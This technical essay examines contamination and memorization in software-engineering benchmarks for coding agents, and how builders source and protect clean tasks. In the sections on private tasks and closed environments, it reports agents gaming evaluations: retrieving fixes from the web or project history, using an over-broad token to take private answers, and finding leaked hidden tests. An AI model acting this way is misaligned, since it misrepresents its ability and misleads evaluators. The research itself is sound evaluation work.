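Liang and colleagues also tested whether models had memorized the solution itself. They deleted the functions that each fix changes and had models rewrite them from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also appeared in the reference version. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other popular projects.

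This overlap could arise because a model memorized the old, faulty function, which is usually almost identical to the fixed one. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each output with both versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' output was closer to the fixed code. On the newer issues, six of the eight models in this test produced code closer to the faulty version. This comparison gives better evidence of exposure to the fixes than overlap alone, although a model that works out the correct change would also produce code closer to the fixed version.

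In a third test, each model saw only the lines just before a change and had to continue the file. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the highest share of any model tested, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%, the lowest. Liang and colleagues report no comparison group for this test, and a good programmer could guess some of the one- and two-line changes.

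### Questioning a model about a task

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's label, issue, solution and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out details and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed beyond what was in the questions. A second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in the cases rated "strong", and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

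The three published examples prove different things. Gemini 3 Flash recited the username fix with its line numbers. Its supposed quotation from Grosse's report also contained the merged pattern, which starts with `^`, although the report had proposed `\A`. Gemini must have learned the merged pattern from the fix, later code or a copy of the benchmark's solution.

For another Django task, GPT-5.2 received the label and part of the issue's title, which was about not querying the database when the username is `None`. The model named the right file and method and gave the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. Passwords weren't in the hint, so the password check is better evidence than the username check that the model remembered the fix.

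Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word. Those lines were in Astropy until the fix deleted them, and the question described what the fix did, so a model that had memorized only the old code could have given the same answer.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks showed strong contamination, so the audit gives no value for $c$ in the formula above. A questioner who knows the answer and has 15 turns will find the most striking cases, but failing to find contamination doesn't prove that the model never saw the task.

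The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete solution from memory. The benchmark is probably less contaminated, but its longer solutions are also much harder to reproduce exactly.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, do estimate how common recall is. People split each issue into pieces and revealed them to the model one round at a time, from the broadest to the most specific, along with the task's label. The model couldn't see the code, solution or tests. After each round, the reviewers checked its answer for correct details that the prompt hadn't yet given, and classed the evidence as one of four types:

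- no useful recall;
- recall of the affected files or functions;
- recall of the logic of the fix;
- recall of actual lines from the solution or details of its tests.

For every model Chen, Yang and colleagues examined, over 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified showed clear signs of leakage, and over 18% reached the last level. Tasks that showed signs of leakage but did not reach the last level may have another explanation. A model that knows Django can often name the affected file after reading half an issue, and can sometimes deduce the fix as well. The researchers do not describe running the same test on tasks created after the models were trained, which would have shown how often reviewers mistake a good guess for recall.

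### Comparing solutions with the reference

If an agent copies a solution from memory, its patch should look like the original. Raghavendra and colleagues checked this for SWE Atlas, whose refactoring tasks are based on merged pull requests. For each successful run, they compared the set of lines that the agent added, $A$, with the set that the reference solution added, $B$, using the Jaccard similarity:

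$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The overlap score is 1 for identical sets of lines and 0 for sets with no line in common. On refactoring tasks, the average score was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents wrote their own solutions, since memorized solutions would mostly score near 1.

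These numbers understate how much the refactoring patches overlap. Two 100-line patches have a similarity of only 0.50 if they share 67 lines, and 0.35 if they share 52. If the agents' patches were about as long as the originals, they shared roughly half to two-thirds of their lines. This doesn't prove that the agents remembered the originals, because refactoring often means moving existing code, and two programmers who move the same function will add many of the same lines. But since these numbers are averages, a few patches could still be exact copies.

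Wu and colleagues explain that similarity between an agent's patch and the original fix is an unreliable sign of contamination. An agent can arrive at the same patch by reasoning from the issue, especially if the fix is short. It can also remember how a fix works but write it differently, and a long session of edits and test runs changes the code further. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't rule out contamination.

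### Using dates and popularity

A model can't have learned a fix that didn't exist when its training ended, so a lower resolve rate on tasks from after that date may be a sign of contamination. In 2023, the SWE-bench team looked for a link between a task's date and its difficulty and found none. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) still cites this result as a reason to think that contamination has limited impact. But the best model in the team's main comparison solved only about 45 of the 2,294 tasks, so a split by date could easily have missed a real effect.

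Nobody can repeat the comparison on SWE-bench Verified with current models. Wu and colleagues note that most of the fixes date from before 2023, while nearly all leading models have training cutoffs in 2024 or later. A builder would need newer tasks, which may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to contamination.

Comparing two models with different training cutoffs can help separate the effect of exposure from that of task difficulty. Suppose the older model solves 60% of the tasks from before both cutoffs and 50% of the tasks from between them, while the newer model solves 70% and 66%. The older model drops by 10 points and the newer one by 4. Both models faced the same tasks, so the 6-point difference may come from the newer model's exposure to the later ones. This reasoning fails if the newer model's other improvements help more with the later tasks.

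Popularity is a cruder measure of exposure. Popular projects are copied and discussed more online, so models should remember them better. *The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) found that showing a model several excerpts of code from each of a few files worked better than showing it one excerpt from each of many files. To see whether memory explained this, the paper compared the size of the effect with each project's number of GitHub stars in SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was only about 0.12. The effect was 9 points for Astropy, with about 4,000 stars, and 10 points for scikit-learn, with about 60,000.

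This null result concerns their choice of excerpts and doesn't show whether memory raises scores in general. With 12 projects, a correlation of 0.12 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.65. Adkins and Trapaidze add that all the projects are popular, so the correlation wouldn't reveal an effect that memory had on all of them. A builder also can't use stars to identify which of the 231 Django tasks a model has seen, because all of them get the same value.

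### Tracing a fix through the project's history

BenchChecker, a program by Wu and colleagues, looks for contamination without asking a model about the fix. It first tests whether a project was in the training data, then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the training cutoff. If both are true, the model has probably read the fix.

For the first stage, the program looks for snippets that recur within the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. It gives the model the text before the word and counts a hit if the model produces exactly that word. If a model that never saw the project would get a hit with probability $P_0$, the chance of at least $k$ hits in $n$ attempts is

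$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}.$$

With $P_0=0.1$ and 50 attempts, about five hits would be expected by chance. Twelve or more would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so that many hits would be strong evidence that the project was in the training data. BenchChecker also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

In the second stage, the program compares the lines of the fix with the project's code at the cutoff. If the comparison is inconclusive, perhaps because someone has since reorganised the code, it puts the later code into the faulty version and runs the task's tests. If they pass, it counts the fix as present.

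Wu and colleagues validated the method on three open models whose training data they could check. For one of them, StarCoder2, it found 97.9% of the contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. Four older methods, which rely on the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, did little better than chance, partly because many fixes are tiny. The fix for one Astropy task replaces the number `1` with the variable `right`, which barely changes the probability of the surrounding text.

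For closed models, the first stage contributes little on these benchmarks because every project tested positive in every closed model. The result then depends on dates and on whether the fix survived. The method also doesn't account for other ways a model could have seen the fix. If a later change removed a fix from Django before the cutoff, the fix would still be in the pull request and in SWE-bench's public files. The program may therefore class some tasks as clean even though a model has memorized them.

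### How far memory raises scores

A model that remembers a fix may not have needed to. The username report contains a working pattern, so an agent that can recite the fix would almost certainly have solved the task anyway. The `edit_only` request, however, doesn't include the required name. Recall therefore matters most where the tests are unfair or the search is long. OpenAI reports evidence that exposed models succeed more often, and attributes this to extra information that helps with underspecified tests, but it gives no figure for the effect.

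Training on a fix doesn't guarantee that a model will solve the task either. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all of the top ten submissions failed, even though the fixes were probably in their training data. In 16 of these, the agents changed the wrong part of the code. One task needed a one-line change to a Django function that handles time zones, and the agent edited a neighbouring function instead. All ten also solved 61 tasks whose fixes the program classed as unseen.

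To estimate the effect on scores, Wu and colleagues removed the flagged tasks and recalculated the October 2025 leaderboard. For models in the Claude 4 family, this left 174 of the 500 tasks. The top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the top ten fell by an average of 6.4 points.

The 174 unflagged tasks are harder, though. By human estimates, 25 of them (14%) take one to four hours, compared with 42 of the full 500 (8%). Weighting each submission's results on the unflagged tasks to match the original mix of time bands reduces the average fall to about 3.3 points. Only two pairs of neighbouring submissions then swap ranks, so the flagged tasks inflated scores but had little effect on the ranking.

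Memorization seems to matter more on long tasks. When Wu and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, every top-ten submission lost at least a fifth of its resolve rate in the one-to-four-hour band. This finding rests on 25 tasks or fewer, and most of the submissions use closely related models, so their results aren't independent.

Wu and colleagues also report that the overall drop shrank from 42.5% of the original score for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model, and they read this as a sign that newer models generalise better. That is plausible, but the harder mix of tasks also hurts weaker models more. Newer models may also have been trained on the benchmark's files, which would raise their scores on both flagged and unflagged tasks and make the gap look smaller.

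Another way to estimate the effect is to disguise the project. Chen, Yang and colleagues reworded the issues, renamed the project's files and functions, changed the order of the code, and rewrote the parts near the bug without changing what they do. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translates the agent's commands back to the original names, so the underlying bug and the tests stay the same. All four models did worse:

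| Model | Original project | Disguised project | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini took more actions on disguised projects, and over 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions on the disguised version instead of 37 on the original, but submitted the same patch.

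Some of this loss has causes other than memorized fixes. `LedgerSuite` is a worse name than `QuerySet` for a set of database queries, and would slow down a person too. Disguising Django also prevents an agent from using its general knowledge of Django, which is an advantage in everyday work.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the disguise itself made tasks harder by testing GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks from after its release. The model resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This is encouraging, but a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only about four points, or four or five tasks, and could easily go undetected in a set of 110.

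These studies suggest that memorization raises SWE-bench Verified scores by at least a few points for models from 2025 and 2026. The disguise experiments probably overstate this effect because they also keep models from using legitimate knowledge. BenchChecker may understate the effect because it doesn't detect exposure to the benchmark's files.

### Leaving remembered tasks out of the score

Some model developers now check for memorization themselves. Raghavendra and colleagues report that Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.7 for signs of memorization on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and left the suspicious tasks out of its headline scores.

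How much this helps depends on how accurate the screening is. With 100 tasks, the model in the earlier example would have seen 20 and solved 18 of them. It would have solved 40 of the other 80. A perfect screen removes only the 20 seen tasks and gives the correct score of 50%. A screen that removes just 10 of the seen tasks, including 9 that the model solved, leaves 49 solved out of 90, or 54%. A screen that removes all 20, but also 10 unseen tasks that the model solved, leaves 30 solved out of 70, or 43%. This last error is likely if the screen looks for similarity to the reference solution, because a correct short fix often matches the reference and a failed attempt rarely does.

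Screening also makes scores harder to compare. If two developers each remove the tasks that their own model has memorized, their scores cover different sets of tasks, and the developer with the stricter screen may remove more of its model's easy successes. A fairer comparison would remove every task flagged for either model from both scores. This requires the list of removed tasks and each model's result on them, as well as the headline score.

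## Sourcing tasks that models are unlikely to have seen

Benchmark builders can't remove anything from a model's training data, but they can look for tasks whose solutions probably never entered it. They usually take recent code changes, use code that model developers may avoid or cannot obtain, or keep new solutions unpublished. They also have to stop agents from finding published solutions during the test.

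### Taking only recent changes

Whether a task counts as newer than a model's training cutoff depends on which date the builder uses. Suppose the cutoff is 31 January 2026, and a contributor opened a pull request in early January that the project merged in March. The task looks new by its merge date, but the solution was public before the cutoff. The issue date is usually safer, because a fix seldom appears before anyone has reported the problem. Either date is only as reliable as the developer's stated cutoff, and later rounds of training may use newer material.

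*SWE-bench Goes Live!* introduced SWE-bench-Live, which selects tasks by the date of the issue. Its first release has 1,319 Python tasks from issues filed between January 2024 and April 2025. The Microsoft team planned to add tasks every month, and by June 2025 the benchmark had 1,565 tasks from 164 projects.

A recent task can still predate a model's training cutoff. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the team tested, in February 2025, so its training data could have included fixes from much of 2024. If remembering those fixes had helped, the model should have done better on older tasks, but its resolve rate showed no clear trend across quarters. However, each quarter has only about 250 tasks, so a real difference of five or six percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

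The same agent resolved 43.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of those in SWE-bench-Live. The SWE-bench-Live paper suggests this may be a sign of overfitting to the older benchmark. Task size explains the gap at least as well, since the average fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 102.6 lines, about seven times as many as in SWE-bench Verified. The agent resolved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose fixes change fewer than five lines in a single file. Screening may also contribute to the gap, because OpenAI's reviewers removed many unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-bench-Live relied on automatic checks.

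A comparison within SWE-bench-Live avoids some of these problems. The benchmark takes 216 of its tasks from eight projects that SWE-bench also uses. The agent resolved 22.96% of these tasks and 18.89% of the others, even though the eight projects are larger on average. The 4.1-point difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so it is weak evidence that agents have an advantage on those projects.

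Another drawback of recent changes is that more of them involve AI. For his code-review benchmark, Kumar collects pull requests from a six-month window and drops any in which more than 30% of the review comments seem to come from AI tools. Builders of coding tasks may need a similar check on the solutions. If a model wrote the reference solution and the tests depend on its choices, agents that use the same model could have an unfair advantage.

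### Comparing scores from different months

For the SWE-rebench leaderboard, Andriushchenko and the rest of the Nebius team collect issues and fixes from after models' training cutoffs and group them into monthly sets of tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues explain that the team runs every model itself, with one simple scaffold and identical prompts, so developers can't tune the setup to the benchmark. To compare two models, a reader can look only at the months after both cutoffs.

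Scores from different months are much harder to compare because the tasks are different. For an agent that solves about half of 50 tasks each month, the difference between two monthly scores has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The same agent, unchanged, could easily score 42% one month and 58% the next. To narrow the 95% interval for the difference to ±5 points, a builder would need about 770 tasks each month.

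The rules can change too. According to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*, the February 2026 update replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on the amount of text in the model's context. Agents that take many small steps may have scored higher as a result without getting better at programming. A later update to Andriushchenko's leaderboard put March, April and part of May into one batch of 110 tasks. Larger batches give steadier scores, but their oldest tasks have been public for longer by the time they reach the leaderboard.

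Running the old and new models on the same tasks removes most of these problems, but only if the tasks are clean for both. If the solution to task $j$ became public on date $d_j$, and the two models have cutoffs $c_1$ and $c_2$, the task is clean for both when

$$d_j>\max(c_1,c_2).$$

Tasks soon stop meeting this condition as new models are released. The spring batch averages about 44 tasks a month. A model with a cutoff of 1 January has four months of clean tasks on 1 May, or about 176. If a second model has a cutoff of 1 April, only about 44 tasks are clean for both, and a score of 50% on those has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points. None of the spring tasks will be clean for the next generation of models, which will have cutoffs in the summer. The builder has to keep collecting tasks for as long as anyone uses the benchmark, which leaves little time to check each one by hand.

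A short window also favours projects that happen to close many issues in that period. In the first release of SWE-bench-Live, three of the 93 projects supply 323 of the 1,319 tasks.

### Relying on copyleft licences

Deng and colleagues took both the public and the held-out tasks in SWE-Bench Pro from projects with copyleft licences. They argue that these licences create a legal barrier to using the code in commercial training data. A company might fear, for example, that its model will reproduce copyleft code inside a customer's closed-source product.

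The code is still public, however, so web crawlers can collect it as easily as any other code. The licence protects a task only if model developers filter their training data by licence, and Deng and colleagues present no evidence that they do. A filter could also miss copies, because forks may lack the licence file and people who quote a few lines in a forum answer rarely mention the licence.

The best evidence that copyleft licences reduce contamination is that OpenAI found rarer and milder cases of recall in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. But this could also be because SWE-Bench Pro has longer solutions and came out two years after the original SWE-bench, so its tasks had less time to spread. A proper test would compare fixes of similar size and age from copyleft and permissive projects of similar popularity.

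Any protection is incomplete. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 has a note about evidence of memorization beside the SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic had also flagged some of the benchmark's tasks when it screened Claude Opus 4.7.

A rule that tasks must come from copyleft projects is easy to apply but excludes many good projects. Kumar draws extra tasks from copyleft projects without requiring a copyleft licence for all tasks.

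### Holding tasks back and buying private code

SWE-Bench Pro has three parts with different levels of secrecy:

| Part | Tasks | Projects | Code | Tasks and solutions in benchmark form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Public | Public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Public | Private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private | Private |

The held-out split keeps models from training on the benchmark's files and keeps developers from tuning their agents to its tasks. But the original fixes remain in the projects' public histories.

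Deng and colleagues reserve SWE-Bench Pro's held-out split for detecting overfitting. Suppose a model scores 60% on both the public and the held-out tasks, and its successor scores 80% on the public tasks but only 65% on the held-out ones. The new 15-point gap would suggest that the successor had learned something specific to the public tasks. The two sets don't need to be equally hard, because earlier models' scores show how large the gap normally is. The original paper reports no scores for the held-out split.

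The commercial split gives stronger protection against contamination because its code isn't public. Models already scored lower on it than in the public runs with a $2 limit, and the gap is much wider in the main evaluation, where Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the commercial ones, and GPT-5 resolved 41.8% and 15.7%.

These gaps are not clear evidence of memorization, because the public and commercial tasks come from entirely different software. The gap also depends on how much the agent may spend. The $2 limit reduces Claude Sonnet 4's gap from 33.6 points to 8.5, although the model had memorized the same amount in both cases.

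Comparing a newer model with an older one that can't have seen the public fixes would help show whether contamination explains the newer model's lower score on commercial tasks. If the older model resolves 30% of the public tasks and 15% of the commercial ones, and the newer model resolves 60% and 30%, both do half as well on commercial code, so the newer model's 30-point gap would be no sign of contamination. If the newer model resolved only 15% of the commercial tasks, contamination would be a more likely explanation, though not the only one.

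The ranking also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.9 points ahead of GPT-5 on the public tasks but 6.6 points behind on the commercial ones. With 276 tasks, a 6.6-point lead is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. Claude may have had more exposure to the public projects, or GPT-5 may be better at the kind of code that startups write.

Private tasks can also leak. Anyone who tests a closed model has to send the requests and much of the code to the developer's servers, and trust the developer not to train on them. Answers can leak by accident too. During the development of *SlackBench* (2026), which tests agents on collaborative projects based on real repositories, the researchers gave agents an access token that also opened the private repository with the answers, and a few agents took them. The team now plans to give the full set of answers only to researchers who ask for it.

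### Writing solutions that nobody has published

When experts write a new solution and keep it private, the task can stay uncontaminated for years, even for models with later training cutoffs, as long as nobody publishes the same change. The project's own developers might do so, especially if the task comes from an open issue, so *ExpertCrowd-SWE* monitors the original projects for changes that overlap with its solutions.

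An author may also reinvent a task from another benchmark. To check for this, the team compared its 100 tasks with 499,647 task records from 93 public datasets. It looked for matching commits and task labels, then measured how similar the requests and code were in meaning. A language model reviewed the closest pairs and found no duplicates, though a minority of the tasks involve the same part of a project as a public task.

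Programs usually measure similarity in meaning by turning each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure for two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, it is $24/25=0.96$. Kumar excludes any pull request whose similarity to material from known benchmarks is above 0.85, so he would exclude one that scored 0.96.

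A fixed similarity threshold can flag unrelated issues that use the same template and miss issues in which two people describe the same bug in very different words. It therefore makes sense to check commits as well and have a person or a model read the closest pairs.

Even a perfect comparison would find overlap only with the datasets it covers. Such comparisons are still useful because developers train agents on public task collections, but a solution could also be in a personal fork, a blog post or privately licensed code.

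A new task can still come from a codebase that models have seen. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* acknowledges that its projects are public and probably in models' training data, so the benchmark tests new problems in familiar code. This makes it suitable for predicting how well an agent will work on popular open-source software, but less useful to a company whose code no model has seen.

### Rewording requests and changing test values

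*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) rewrites its task requests so that an agent searching the web for the wording won't find the original issue. Its coding section has 80 tasks, 34 of which start from a real change to a public project. The others use code that the team rebuilt from scratch or invented. Each request is a short, informal message from someone such as a product manager or tester, and leaves out the cause of the problem and the solution.

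The fixes for the 34 tasks from real changes are still public, and a model may recognise the problem once it sees the code. In an experiment with disguised projects by Chen, Yang and colleagues, rewording lowered scores much less than renaming files and functions did, which suggests that rewording does little to stop models relying on memory. Tencent acknowledges that models may have seen the original changes, and claims only that its method makes the requests hard to look up. The informal requests deliberately leave out details, so the graders need extra care to accept every reasonable solution.

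A builder can also change the tests. Some tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ask an agent to update a program to a newer version of a public standard. The official tests for these standards are public, so an agent could write the expected outputs into its code. The graders therefore add modified tests. For the blockchain Ethereum, for example, these tests use different account balances and computation limits, which changes the correct outputs. An agent that knows only the official outputs will fail, but one that remembers a complete working program will still pass.

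### Closing off the test environment

An agent that hasn't memorized a fix may still be able to look it up. The fix for a task taken from an open-source repository is usually on the public web, and sometimes also in a copy of the project's later commit history that the builder left in the container.

In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own AI agent, measured how often an agent retrieves a fix instead of working it out. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes using a model to audit 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditing model was given each request and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as ones in which the agent had retrieved the fix. Jain doesn't report how often the auditing model was wrong.

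Cursor then removed the projects' histories and blocked nearly all internet access:

| Model | Open environment | Closed environment | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. Cursor prefers its own private benchmark, so it has some interest in showing that public ones are unreliable. But it had no reason to exaggerate the largest loss in the table, which was for its own model, Composer 2.5.

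An agent may look up a fix it doesn't need. Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), yet its score fell by only 14.1 points. If all the losses were on those tasks, the agent could solve about three-quarters of them by itself. Similarly, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model that had copied solutions from GitHub still passed 68% of those tasks without access to the site. The share of runs with a retrieved fix therefore greatly overstates how much retrieval inflates the score.

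Another repair of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, also measured the effect of blocking these sources. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 186 of one model's passes became failures with the sources blocked, and 15 of its failures became passes. The 15 new passes show how much results vary from run to run, so a similar number of the new failures may be due to chance.

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in game programming. It tested five combinations of model and scaffold on 23 tasks set in full game projects, with and without internet access. Four of the five retrieved the original source code when they had access, and all four scored higher than they did without it. Each task is worth 4.3 points, so any one of these gains could be luck, but if access made no difference, all four scores would rise only about 6% of the time.

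How often agents search online varies a lot. In an open-network trial with the repaired tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. The clearer requests may have given it less reason to search, though the models and instructions also differed. Jain observed more attempts when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping.

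Builders restrict what an agent can access to different degrees. CAIS removes the project's history until the agent has finished and blocks a list of GitHub addresses, but warns that more capable models may find other ways around these restrictions. A list of blocked sites can't include every copy of a project. Cursor blocks everything except services that supply software packages, and some of those may offer a later version of the project that includes the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* allows a connection only to the model.

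The container can reveal that a fix exists. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The container had a newer version of jq installed that didn't have the bug. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution.

A closed environment is less like a real job, in which programmers read documentation online and download packages. The builder also has to install everything the task needs in advance. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 32 tasks need downloads during grading, so the network opens again after the agent stops. Closing the network also doesn't prevent a model from reproducing solutions it learned in training. The fixes in that benchmark are older than the models it evaluates, so the 99.4% that Claude Opus 5 scored with the network closed may include such solutions.

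### Marking and locking the files

A canary string is a long, random piece of text that a builder puts in every file of a benchmark. Model developers can search their training data for it and delete any document that contains it. The string can also reveal exposure after training, because a model that can complete it was almost certainly trained on a marked file. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* offers canary strings as an option for detecting such exposure.

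A builder can also put the files in a password-protected archive. The password can be public, since the aim is only to stop web crawlers from reading the files. OpenAI recommends both passwords and strict filtering for canary strings, but gives no measurements of how well they work.

Canary strings and locked benchmark files are easy to add, but both depend on other people. Model developers have to filter out data that contains the string, and nobody may remove the string or post an unlocked copy. In Cursor's audit, one agent found a copy of SWE-bench on the web that showed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Both measures also protect only the benchmark's own files, since the maintainers of a project like Django won't put a canary string in every fix that might later become a task.

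### Weighing secrecy against outside scrutiny

Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret reduces the risk of contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to check them for faults. Because SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were available, OpenAI could estimate that about 30% of them were broken, and Scale AI and Reflection AI could then repair the broken ones. If the 858 held-out tasks have a similar rate of faults, about 260 of them are broken, and outsiders can't identify which ones.

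Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. It should describe how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what the builder did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should report a separate score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or testing other companies' models.

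The demand is reasonable, and builders can meet most of it without publishing the tasks. But an audit trail for a secret benchmark is still the builder's own account, so readers can't tell whether the checks the builder claims to have made were any good.

Tencent publishes its tasks in full, including tests and solutions, so anyone can rerun a task or dispute how it is graded. The team expects that models will eventually train on the tasks, and plans to replace them with new versions.

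*ExpertCrowd-SWE* publishes 24 tasks and holds back 76. Outsiders can check the quality of the published tasks, but 24 are too few to show much about the rest. Even if the team had chosen the 24 at random and outsiders found no faults in them, as many as ten of the other 76 could still be faulty.

An independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement could check the private tasks without exposing them. Builders could also publish each private set when they retire it. Outsiders would then be able to find faults, correct the record and judge whether to trust the builder's next benchmark, although too late to change a model's launch. Secrecy makes most sense for the solutions and tests of a set in current use, and much less for a set that has saturated.

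### Measures, protection and cost

The measures protect against different kinds of exposure, so builders often combine several. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, for example, uses unpublished solutions, a held-out split, overlap screening and a closed environment.

| Measure | Exposure it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recent changes only | Training on fixes from before the cutoff | Constant collection, small sets, and scores that are hard to compare across months |
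| Copyleft projects | Training by developers who filter code by licence | Fewer projects to choose from |
| Held-out tasks | Training on the benchmark's files and tuning to its tasks | Outsiders can't check the tasks |
| Private code | Training on the code, the issues and the fixes | Buying the code, legal limits on release, and no outside checks |
| Unpublished solutions | Training on the fix, or finding it online | Many hours of expert work per task |
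| Overlap screening | Accidental copies of tasks in public datasets | Computing time and a review of the closest matches |
| Reworded requests | Finding the original issue by searching for its text | Writing time, and a higher risk of unfair grading |
| Changed test values | Reusing memorized outputs | Working out the correct new outputs |
| Closed test environment | Looking up the fix during the test | Less realistic work and more setup |
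| Canary strings and passwords | Automatic collection of the benchmark's files | Little effort, but reliance on developers and users to cooperate |
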